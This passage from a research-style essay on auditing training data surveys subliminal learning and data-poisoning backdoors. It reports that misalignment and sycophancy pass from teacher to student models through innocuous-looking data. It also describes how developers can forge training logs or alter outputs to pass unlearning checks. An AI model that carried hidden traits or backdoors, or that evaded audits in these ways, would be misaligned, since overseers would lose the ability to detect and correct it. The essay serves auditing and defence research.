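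3. So the data is inert with respect to that behaviour.

The auditor can often check the first premise by reading the data. The second sounds like common sense, but it is false.

### Owls and numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it to love owls. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers such as 285, 574, 384, and discarded every response that broke a strict format, so only numbers remained. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining responses. The student never received the prompt about owls, but it became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

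The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models from the GPT-4.1 family named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students of a teacher with no favourite. Both groups trained only on numbers, so the difference must come from the teacher's preference rather than from training on numbers in general.

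Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and with step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In one test the teacher was misaligned, and they kept only those of its solutions that were correct and looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Language models could not reliably find the hidden traits in the data, and neither could the researchers when they read many of the examples. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) likewise reports that neither leading models nor human annotators could effectively identify such signals.

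The effect depended on which model received the data. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model, but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The *Nature* paper *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* therefore limits the effect to base models that are the same or behave alike. The same file of numbers can change one model and look inert for another, so an auditor has to know which model wrote the data as well as what it contains.

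*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher model can pass a new skill, not just a simple trait like a favourite animal, to a student model through unrelated data. The teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which the student could not do beforehand.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether ordinary prose leaves less room for hidden signals than lists of numbers do, by fixing the meaning of the text in advance. They asked GPT-4.1 nano to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, both with and without a prompt to love dolphins. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words associated with dolphins.

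Students trained on the dolphin-lover's paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students trained on the neutral paraphrases. Gisler and colleagues then had the teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies. The teacher did so faithfully, but training on its paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18.1 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults did not significantly change it, so repeated mentions of dolphins do not explain the result. An auditor who read this second dataset would predict an effect in the wrong direction.

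The effect varied by animal. It was 11.1 points for eagles, but only 2.6 for elephants and 2.1 for wolves. The estimate for owls was 3.6 points, larger than two of the significant estimates, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two trainable parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Its tendency to name owls is $a$, and its output on a number task is $h = ca + b$, where $c$ is a fixed connection that random initialisation set to 1. Training a teacher to name owls raises $a$ to 1, which also raises $h$ to 1.

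A student with the same starting values now trains only to output 1 on the number task. Gradient descent raises $a$ and $b$ equally, because both have the same effect on that output, and stops when each is 0.5. Training on numbers alone has given the student half the teacher's tendency to name owls. If the student's $c$ had been −1, the same training would have moved $a$ to −0.5, away from the teacher's value.

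Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for neural networks in general. In its simplest form, the teacher and student share the parameters $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that gives how the model's outputs on some chosen inputs change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its parameters move by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The part of this movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

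$$\Delta^\top \big(\eta J^\top J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or sideways, whatever the inputs are. It moves sideways only if training did not change the teacher's outputs on those inputs. Since the teacher's step reduced its own training loss, the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation. With different starting parameters, the two copies of $J$ differ, and the product can be negative.

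The theorem shows that the second premise does not always hold, but it does not give the size of the effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that the one-step version doesn't describe a full training run, in which the parameters drift and many examples interact.

### A network that learns digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trains on images of digits using only the digit outputs, but the extra outputs also change because they share the network's inner layers. A student with the same starting parameters then trains only to match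 the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

The student never trained on a digit or a label, yet it classified 55 percent of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Results for individual seeds ranged from 26 to 76 percent.

At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the extra outputs with the gradient for classifying digits. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity was positive on 78 percent of steps. When they removed the shared component whenever it was positive, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent. The small overlap, accumulated over about 300 steps, had therefore produced the whole effect.

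An auditor could easily mistake an overlap that small for zero, because it is about half the chance overlap in the earlier TRAK example.

### When the trait fails to appear

Some researchers consider the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students trained with LoRA, a common method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. They fine-tuned one student, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student then mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers about favourite animals when given that prompt, but in only 0.9 percent when given Qwen's default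 prompt.

This makes subliminal learning a less reliable way to pass on a trait, but it also makes negative test results less convincing. Testing that student with only the default prompt would have missed a preference that was almost total under another prompt.

Later work also contradicts the claim that the effect requires LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it by training all 160 million parameters of a model with plain gradient descent. They also found that a shared starting point helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. They trained thousands of students with many different settings and counted those that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students passed this test, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points.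 When the two models had different starting parameters and different data orders, 19 percent passed, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Most of these effects were tiny, though the largest was 61 points, and a comparison of averages could have missed them.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies. In the 160-million-parameter models, these lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the effect, so much of the signal was how often each number appeared. In another experiment, the student wrote its own training text, with references to the animal removed, and the teacher supplied only probabilities for each next token. The student still picked up the preference. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin (2026) found that misalignment also spreads this way, and more strongly than through ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's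 text. Reading the training text would not reveal the teacher's influence, because the teacher did not write it.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why some traits don't appear in the student. The teacher's prompt shifts its activations in one direction, and training on the teacher's outputs shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. For some animals, such as raccoons and frogs, pushing the original model's activations in that direction does not change its stated favourite, and students did not pick up these preferences either. In related experiments, students' activations shifted in the teacher's direction even when this had no visible effect on what they wrote.

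A test for the teacher model's own trait may also miss a change in the student model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student often becomes more likely to express a trait related to the teacher's.

### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

An auditor usually doesn't know which trait to test for. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write the suspicious data. SALVE first finds the best prompt as a set of numbers, which the model can process but people can't read. It then asks the model to put this prompt into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. On number lists from teacher models that preferred one of four animals, 18 of 20 recovered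 prompts named the right animal.

SALVE also identified the animal for students that had shown almost no change, including two Llama 3 models. This suggested that the preference was present in the data but the training method had not passed it on. Hu and colleagues tested this by adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, and separately by training only the parameters that represent input tokens. Either change made the preference appear in the Llama models. A dataset that is inert under one training recipe may have an effect under another, even with the same model.

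The method also worked on 25,000 pairs of real preference data that the researchers had selected to secretly favour sycophancy or misalignment. But a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, so a harmless result does not rule out other effects.

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (October 2026), Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues went further and removed unknown traits from the student. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets from the same teacher, covering different tasks. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on each dataset and records how the parameters change. The skills the student learns should vary from task to task, while the teacher's trait should affect every dataset in much the same way.

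Suppose three datasets move the student by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill, and by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait. The average change is 6 for the skill and 1 for the trait, so an average would mostly reflect the skill. STIFLE divides each average by its variance, which is 10.67 for the skill and 0.02 for the trait. This gives about 0.56 for the skill and 50 for the trait, so the trait stands out. For a real model, the estimated direction is proportional to $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$, where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets.

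Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with ten tasks, including number lists, code, mathematics and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's parameters. This removed the animal preferences with almost no loss of skill on the tasks where they measured it. Subtracting several times as much made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which researchers can use to identify the trait.

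These are good results, but they cover only animal preferences in one model trained with LoRA, and the teacher had the same prompt for every task. STIFLE also returns a direction whether or not there is a trait. The proof that it finds the right direction assumes that the trait affects all the datasets consistently and is not needed for the tasks. Egan and colleagues leave triggered behaviour to future work, and argue that a trait which transfers inconsistently is not much of a threat because the student won't express it reliably. That seems too optimistic, since a model that gives dangerous advice in only one situation can still do harm.

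### A few documents among billions

A small share of the training data is also not enough to show that a set of documents had no effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included a few poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

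Without the trigger, the models wrote normally, so ordinary tests would not reveal the change. Unlike the owl-lover's numbers, these documents contain material related to the behaviour, and someone who read one might notice it, but it is difficult to find 250 of them in a dataset of 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a less crude effect than gibberish. When they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

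Searching the data for the unwanted output may not help either. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that a language model learned a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its pretraining data, from altered text that made up less than 0.005 percent of that data. The technique has a benign purpose, which is to let a dataset's owner check whether someone has trained a model on it.

### Harmless facts that form a persona

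Training items that are harmless individually can change a model's behaviour when combined. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) reported that fine-tuning on individually harmless facts can give a model a new persona. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), models in that work that were fine-tuned on facts from a particular century later reasoned as if they were living in it.

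*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) measured how much the combination of facts matters, using biographical facts about historical people. It used the model's internal signals to score how far the model favoured views the person had held. General facts raised the score by 0.33, facts from several other people's lives by 0.67, and facts about the right person by 0.88. The difference of 0.21 between the last two comes from the facts fitting together, but most of the effect did not need a matching set.

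An auditor who reviews such facts one at a time could correctly approve each one and still be wrong to approve the whole dataset. This is another case of joint effects, but here there are no duplicate or obviously related documents to help the auditor notice it.

### Effects that appear only after more training

A test may also find no effect because it was run too early in training. In Blank, Bhatia and colleagues' study, a student trained on numbers from a model that loved peacocks had not acquired the preference after two passes through the data, but had after ten. Kitkana and Arora saw a similar delay when they tested a defence called liminal training, which keeps the student close to the original model at first and then gradually loosens that constraint. In the digit network, the defence slowed the learning, but accuracy still reached 49 percent, compared with 55 percent without it.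 *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports better results in language models, where the defence suppressed a habit of answering in French and kept much of the intended gain in mathematics.

In these cases the student kept training on the same data, but an effect can also stay hidden until a model trains on different data. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes several kinds of backdoor that stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Every test run before then could miss them. Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that produces gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many others can be measured only after fine-tuning on a particular task.

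Attackers designed or simulated these delays, and there is less evidence that ordinary data has delayed effects. The pretraining pages about villains that Vetter and colleagues studied may be an example, but their effect during pretraining is still untested. Later training can also weaken an effect. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

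### What gradient-based attribution could catch

Gradient-based methods could in principle detect subliminal learning, because they measure an example's effect on the parameters rather than its subject matter. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the gradients of subliminal training data correlate with the direction used to give the teacher its trait.

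In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) tested whether gradients can predict the transfer before training. The test compares the student's first update with the direction in which the teacher's parameters moved when the teacher acquired the trait. In the digit network, the result correlated at about 0.95 with the amount that later transferred. The test was not reliable in pretrained language models. For example, Madl removed a company's name from the student's training signal, but the student's probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original level, because related words carried the preference. Sycophancy also transferred, at about 63 percent of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

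Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found that each gradient carries a small but consistent signal, which a few very large gradients can drown out under plain gradient descent. Methods such as TracIn, which assume plain gradient descent, could miss the signal for the same reason.

The decisive test would be to score individual number lists, remove the highest-scoring ones and retrain. *From Data to Behavior* predicts the effects of whole datasets and leaves the search for individual examples to future work. The closest result comes from an experiment on single tokens by Schrodi and colleagues, as described by Nief and colleagues. During training, they hid the tokens where the student and teacher would have made different predictions. This stopped the transfer, but the researchers found the tokens by comparing models' predictions, not by attribution.

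Blank and colleagues found that filtering failed to remove the sycophancy that Olmo 3 learned from neutral-looking preference pairs. When they instead selected the pairs expected to encourage sycophancy most, these made the model hardly more sycophantic than random pairs did.

Researchers have tested attribution on backdoors more directly, with mixed results. TracIn did well in the experiment with science questions described earlier. But in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), gradient-based methods did poorly at finding poisoned examples that closely resembled the clean ones, while a method based on the model's internal representations found nearly all of them. Both experiments started from a prompt that set off the backdoor, which an auditor would not normally have. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) could help auditors find one, because it flags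 prompts that contain a trigger, even in some cases where detectors based on activations do no better than chance.

Paulo and colleagues retrained models to test whether examples with low scores can be safely ignored. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45 percent of its answers to test questions misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained 12 models for each way of choosing that fifth. Removing a random fifth changed little, and removing the highest-scoring fifth lowered the rate to about 40 percent. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55 percent, so those examples had been reducing misalignment. Yet a model trained only on the lowest-scoring 5 percent still gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time. The scores were useful for ranking the examples, but a low score did not mean that an example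 had no effect.

All these examples were openly bad advice. For individually harmless facts that affect behaviour only in combination, low scores would be even weaker evidence of no effect. Delayed effects are even harder to rule out. A gradient computed on the current model reflects only its current behaviour, so an example that matters only after later fine-tuning can score zero. MAGIC could trace such an effect through the later training, but only once that training has taken place.

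## Why a finished model cannot prove that data had no effect

An auditor cannot prove that a document was absent from training by searching the finished parameters for traces of it, even if the developer also provides a complete log of the training run, because different data can produce the same parameters. Reading a dataset also cannot show that it had no effect on a model.

### Forging a training log

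A model with one parameter is enough to show the problem. Suppose it has the squared loss from the earlier toy case, starts at 0, uses a learning rate of 0.5 and trains on two examples at a time. The gradient for a batch is the average of the gradients for its examples, so a batch containing 4 and 8 moves the parameter to 3, and so does a batch containing 5 and 7. If someone asks the developer to remove the 8, the developer can leave the model as it is and claim that the batch was 5 and 7, and all the arithmetic in the training log will still be correct.

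Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that neural networks have the same problem, and call the trick forging. They compare training to building a castle out of toy bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and an identical brick from another friend is still in the box, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle standing. A dishonest builder could paint other bricks to match and claim that the friend's brick was never in the castle, and nobody could tell whether this was true by examining the castle.

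A detailed log does not solve the problem. In an earlier scheme for proving who trained a model, the log contains the parameters after each step and the batch that produced them. A verifier repeats a step and checks that the result lies within a small distance $\tau$ of the next saved parameters. The tolerance is there because hardware can round numbers differently from run to run. A thief who has only the finished model would find it hard to invent such a log. But a developer who wants to disown a document already has a genuine log, and needs to change only the steps that used the document. For each of those steps, the developer looks for a substitute batch $\tilde B_t$ without the document such that

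$$\lVert \theta_{t+1} - g(\theta_t, \tilde B_t) \rVert \le \tau$$

where $g$ is the training step.

Substitutes exist because gradients averaged over large batches tend to be alike. If the examples come independently from one source, the probability that a batch's gradient differs from the overall average by $\tau$ or more is at most $\sigma^2/(b\tau^2)$, where $b$ is the batch size and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of single-example gradients. With large enough batches, almost every batch leads to almost the same step. Thudi and colleagues prove that a developer who can choose the batch size and collect unlimited data can meet any tolerance above zero.

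They also tried forging on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For each step, they drew random batches without the unwanted image and kept the one whose result came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance was about $10^{-6}$. Trying 1,000 substitutes for one step takes about as much computation as 1,000 training steps, which is at most 0.2 percent of the larger Olmo 3 model's pretraining. Forging could therefore take far less computation than honest retraining.

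Thudi and colleagues conclude that no set of parameters or sequence of checkpoints can prove by itself that a record was absent. They add that, where forging is possible, nobody can attribute a model's behaviour to particular data without stronger assumptions about how it was trained. They are right about what can be learned from the finished model, but the data may still have had a definite effect. In the toy case, training on the 4 alone would have moved the parameter to 2 instead of 3, so the 8 made a difference of 1. The batch of 5 and 7 shows only that the model could have ended up at 3 without the 8.

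### Catching a forged log

Even a distance of $10^{-6}$ can be larger than rounding error. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured rounding errors by rerunning training steps many times. For a digit classifier, repeated runs differed by about $10^{-8}$ on the same type of processor and $10^{-7}$ on a different type. They then tested the existing forging methods on several small networks. When they replaced whole batches, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error in two common number formats, and at least 100 times in a coarser format, bfloat16. A verifier who had measured the rounding errors would therefore reject the forged logs.

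Hiding a single example is easier, because the rest of the batch can stay the same. The error was sometimes only ten times the rounding error, and sometimes nearly 100,000 times. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, some substitutions came within the range of rounding error. The method worked best when the model's loss on the example was already low, because the example then had a small gradient and hardly affected the step. Hiding an example that the model saw many times is harder, because the developer has to replace it everywhere it appears, including in early steps where its loss is high.

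These results are less reassuring for language models. Developers often pretrain them in bfloat16, many documents appear only once, and a single step of Olmo 3's pretraining averaged over thousands of documents. Forging comes closest to passing under these conditions. The largest network that Suliman and colleagues tested had 5.7 million parameters, so the question is open for models thousands of times larger. Storage is also an obstacle, because saving all the parameters of the larger Olmo 3 model after every step, at two bytes each, would take more than 32 million gigabytes.

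Choosing the tolerance is also difficult. A verifier who sees errors of $10^{-8}$ on one type of processor might set the limit there, and then reject a genuine log from another type with errors of $10^{-6}$. A looser limit makes forgery easier. Suliman and colleagues describe a stricter proposal by Baluta and colleagues to allow no error, because the same software, hardware and random seeds should reproduce each step exactly. Existing forging methods cannot meet that standard, but checking it requires the original type of hardware, which a verifier may not have.

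Better forging methods may appear, so it matters how many suitable substitutes exist. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, studied the set of data points whose gradients lie within $\tau$ of the gradient for a given record. Under certain smoothness assumptions, the volume of this set is at most proportional to

$$\tau^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of a data point and $r$ is, roughly, the number of directions in which the point can change without much effect on the gradient. If $d - r$ is 10, making the tolerance 100 times stricter reduces this limit by a factor of 10 billion. A developer who draws data at random will therefore almost never find a good substitute. The developer would have to construct one, and a verifier might notice that it doesn't look like natural data.

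This makes forging harder but doesn't rule it out, since a forger can search for rare points. The argument also assumes that data points are spread smoothly over a continuous space, where the chance of finding an exact copy is zero. But web text is made of discrete tokens and contains many copies. A developer who has to remove one copy of a news article may be able to list in its place another copy that the run never used. The substitute would give exactly the same gradient and look natural.

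Both replies concern verifiers who have a log. They give no help to an auditor who has only the final parameters.

### What membership tests can prove

Most people who want to know whether a company trained a model on their work have no training log and can only send prompts to the model. Membership inference is a family of tests that use the model's behaviour, such as an unusually low loss on a text, to guess whether the text was in the training data.

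A test like this proves little unless one knows its false-positive rate, which is how often it would report that a model used the text when it hadn't. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, define this rate for a text $x$ as

$$\Pr_{f \sim \mathrm{Train}(D_0)}\big[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\big]$$

Here $D_0$ is the training data without $x$, $T$ is the test score, and $S$ is the set of scores that count as positive. The probability is over models trained without $x$, so measuring it requires training such models. An outsider doesn't know what else is in a commercial model's data and could hardly afford the training.

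Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other texts, but these comparisons can mislead. Articles published after the model's training data ended may be harder for it to predict because they mention later events. Unpublished drafts from the same author and time are a closer match, but Zhang and colleagues show that they can fail too. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to a name she was equally likely to pick, such as "Leo Osborne", because it learned Harry's name from encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages. A test that compared versions of the text with each name would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

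The owner of a text has sound ways to prove its use in training if they prepare in advance. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article and later check where it ranks among the billion possible numbers by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model never trained on the number, and the number did not influence any other text, every rank is equally likely. The probability that the true number ranks in the top $k$ of $N$ possibilities is then at most $k/N$, so it would rank in the top 10 million by chance at most 1 percent of the time. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, works similarly. Getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt is also strong evidence and needs no preparation.

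None of these methods can prove that a model did not train on a text. Suppose a test detects 10 percent of the texts that a model trained on and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the model trained on a text, a negative result should lower that only to 48 percent. Language models are difficult to test because a single document often leaves only a faint trace, as in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. Even if a model shows no trace of the nine-digit number, it may have trained on the article, because the developer's software might have removed only the number.

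A developer can also dispute a correct finding that an item was in the training data. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used forging to produce training logs that omit the disputed image. This worked for at least 98.8 percent of the images in a dataset of handwritten digits and 87.8 percent in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It failed for outliers, whose gradients other images cannot match. A verifier who had measured the rounding errors could probably reject many of these logs, since Suliman and colleagues found that this method's errors were also too large to be explained by rounding. Even a perfect forgery would only cast doubt on the finding, because showing that the model could have come from other data is not evidence that it did.

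### Absent from the data, or without effect

Knowing whether a document was in the training data does not establish whether it affected the model. A document in the data can have no effect on a given output, just as adding 4 to the numbers 1, 3 and 8 leaves their mean unchanged. A document can also affect a model that never trained on it, as the Harry Potter books could through reviews and fan pages.

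If a document is proven absent from a dataset, its leave-one-out difference is exactly zero for every output and every seed, because deleting it changes nothing. This result needs no tolerance and is stronger than any conclusion from testing outputs. But someone who asks about their medical records may want to know what the model would do if the records had never existed. Answering that would require finding and removing everything that other people or systems had derived from the records, then training again. A company could truthfully say that the records were not in its data even though its model had learned the same details from a summary of them.

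### Checking that a model has forgotten

The same weakness affects a developer's claim to have unlearned some data. The usual checks use the model's outputs, for instance to test whether it has become less accurate or less confident on that data.

A developer can pass these checks without removing the data's influence from the model. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, changed only the final answers of image classifiers and left their internal representations intact. The output checks accepted these altered models about 97 percent of the time. The study did not cover language models, but the checks failed for a general reason. The developer controls the answers that the auditor sees and can change them without changing what the model has learned.

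*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compared 11 unlearning methods for language models. It tested whether each method made the model forget the requested data, kept the model's other abilities, avoided revealing which data was removed, and gave the developer a measurable sign that the removal happened. No method met all four criteria. Three lacked the measurable sign, which is a drop in the probability of answers based on the removed data but not of other answers.

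Even a clear sign of this kind is weak evidence, because a developer can train a model to produce it. Tiwary and colleagues do this openly as part of their method. In their system, the original model then drafts each answer, and a filter rejects drafts that contain the removed data. The system does as well as a properly retrained model on two of the four criteria, including the measurable sign. This may be a useful way to stop a model from repeating private information, but the model that learned the information still writes the answers.

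Researchers can also test the unlearning method instead of one finished model. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly trained small models, each time adding a random selection of batches and then unlearning them. They then tried to guess from the resulting model which batches it had trained on. They measured how much more probable an outcome could be after unlearning than after training without the data. For common shortcuts, such as further training on the remaining data, the audit often showed that this ratio could exceed $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the methods offered no meaningful protection. For methods with a mathematical guarantee, the guesses were much less successful and did not contradict the guarantee. But a better audit might have identified more batches, so the test can disprove a claim of unlearning but cannot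 prove one.

Any test of a finished model has theoretical limits when the developer is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, if secure digital signatures exist, a developer can add a backdoor that uses a secret key to any classifier. Without that key, someone who can only query the altered classifier cannot feasibly find an input where it differs from the original. They also prove that, for one simple type of learning algorithm, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and training data, assuming certain lattice problems are hard.

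In that second result, the developer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A check of the training process therefore has to include the source of randomness as well as the data.

### What the training process can prove

The most reliable way to ensure that a document has no direct effect is to exclude it before training starts. This works for any model and takes almost no effort if the developer knows in advance what to exclude. It is harder to remove a document's effect later or to prove that the document was excluded.

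Sharded training reduces the retraining needed to remove data later. Thudi and colleagues describe SISA, a method in which the developer divides the data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, because the document had no direct effect on the other models.

With 20 equal shards, removing one document takes about a twentieth of the compute of full retraining. But this reduction shrinks as requests accumulate, because 50 documents chosen at random would fall in 18 or 19 of the 20 shards on average. The models also learn less, because each trains on only one shard. If AI2 had trained the larger Olmo 3 model this way, each of the 20 models would have seen about 275 billion tokens instead of 5.5 trillion, and answering a question would have meant running all 20. Sarmasarkar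 and colleagues describe exact methods like this one as largely impractical at scale. Sharding also doesn't prove that the retraining took place, since a developer could forge the log for one shard too.

Cryptography can provide that proof. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the dataset that reveals nothing about the data but prevents the developer from changing it later. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *ZKBoost* (2026) combines the two in a proof of training, which shows that a model is the result of running a stated algorithm on the committed data. The developer could also prove that a certain document is not in the committed dataset.

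A proof that checks every calculation exactly leaves no tolerance for a forger to exploit. But a developer who trained first and committed to a dataset later could still look for a different one that produces exactly the same parameters, for example by swapping in a copy of the document. The proof for that dataset would be valid, because training on it does produce the model. Thudi and colleagues therefore argue that verified computation is not enough without some control over where the data came from. Having the developer commit to the data before training, and letting someone else supply the random seed, would remove much of the developer's freedom to substitute data.

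*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as still at the prototype stage. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the resources that earlier systems needed, including Kaizen, which proves each training step of a neural network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) limits the proof to the few parameters that LoRA adds. The software in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) keeps a signed record of each batch and a compact fingerprint of the parameters, and replays a random sample of steps to check them instead of proving every step.

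| System | What it can show | Scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each training step was correct | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA fine-tuning used the committed data | Inputs of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Liu and Sharma | Whether a run used a given text | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds per proof |

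Proving a full training run is not feasible for large models. If Kaizen's time per step grew in proportion to the number of parameters, proving half a million training steps for the larger Olmo 3 model would take about 44,000 years on the same hardware. Proving fine-tuning is more promising. At the speeds that Akgül and colleagues report, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 5 to 9 hours, though the proof would not cover the original model's training.

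The system that Liang and colleagues built is fast because it proves nothing about training. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Committing first prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the test. However, the proof doesn't show which data the model trained on. If the auditor uses the score in a membership test, which infers whether a text was in the training data, the test's false-positive rate is still unknown even though the score is cryptographically proven.

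Liu and Sharma's signed record is the most practical of these for showing that a run did not use a document, but it requires more trust because it assumes that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate disguised software running on the developer's own computers. It is also less likely to expose a few false steps than many. If the only check were to replay a random 1 percent of steps, 500 false steps would all go undetected less than 1 percent of the time, but a single false step would go undetected 99 percent of the time. A document that appears once in pretraining directly affects only one step.

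### Copies and derived data

Even a perfect proof of training covers only the data in the commitment. Changing one comma in a document gives it a different code, so proving that the original is absent doesn't rule out a lightly edited copy. A developer can also search for near-copies, but translations, paraphrases and summaries are harder to find. In sharded training, retraining the shard that held the original leaves any copy in another shard in place.

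Text written by other models is harder still, because it can carry a document's influence without resembling the document. The owl-loving model's number lists passed on a preference that nobody could find by reading them. To show that a document had no effect through such text, the developer would need proofs for the models that wrote the text, and for any models that wrote those models' training data. Olmo 3, for example, learned partly from responses by Qwen3-32B, whose training data is not public. AI2 could prove every step of Olmo 3's training and still be unable to say whether a document had influenced Olmo 3 through Qwen.

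## Limits that can be guaranteed on an event's effect

Developers can rarely prove that a training event had no effect, but they can sometimes guarantee that its effect is below a stated limit. Differential privacy limits the effect of any single training record on anything the model might do. A newer kind of test puts an upper limit on how many decisions an update changes outside an area the developer declared in advance.

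### Differential privacy

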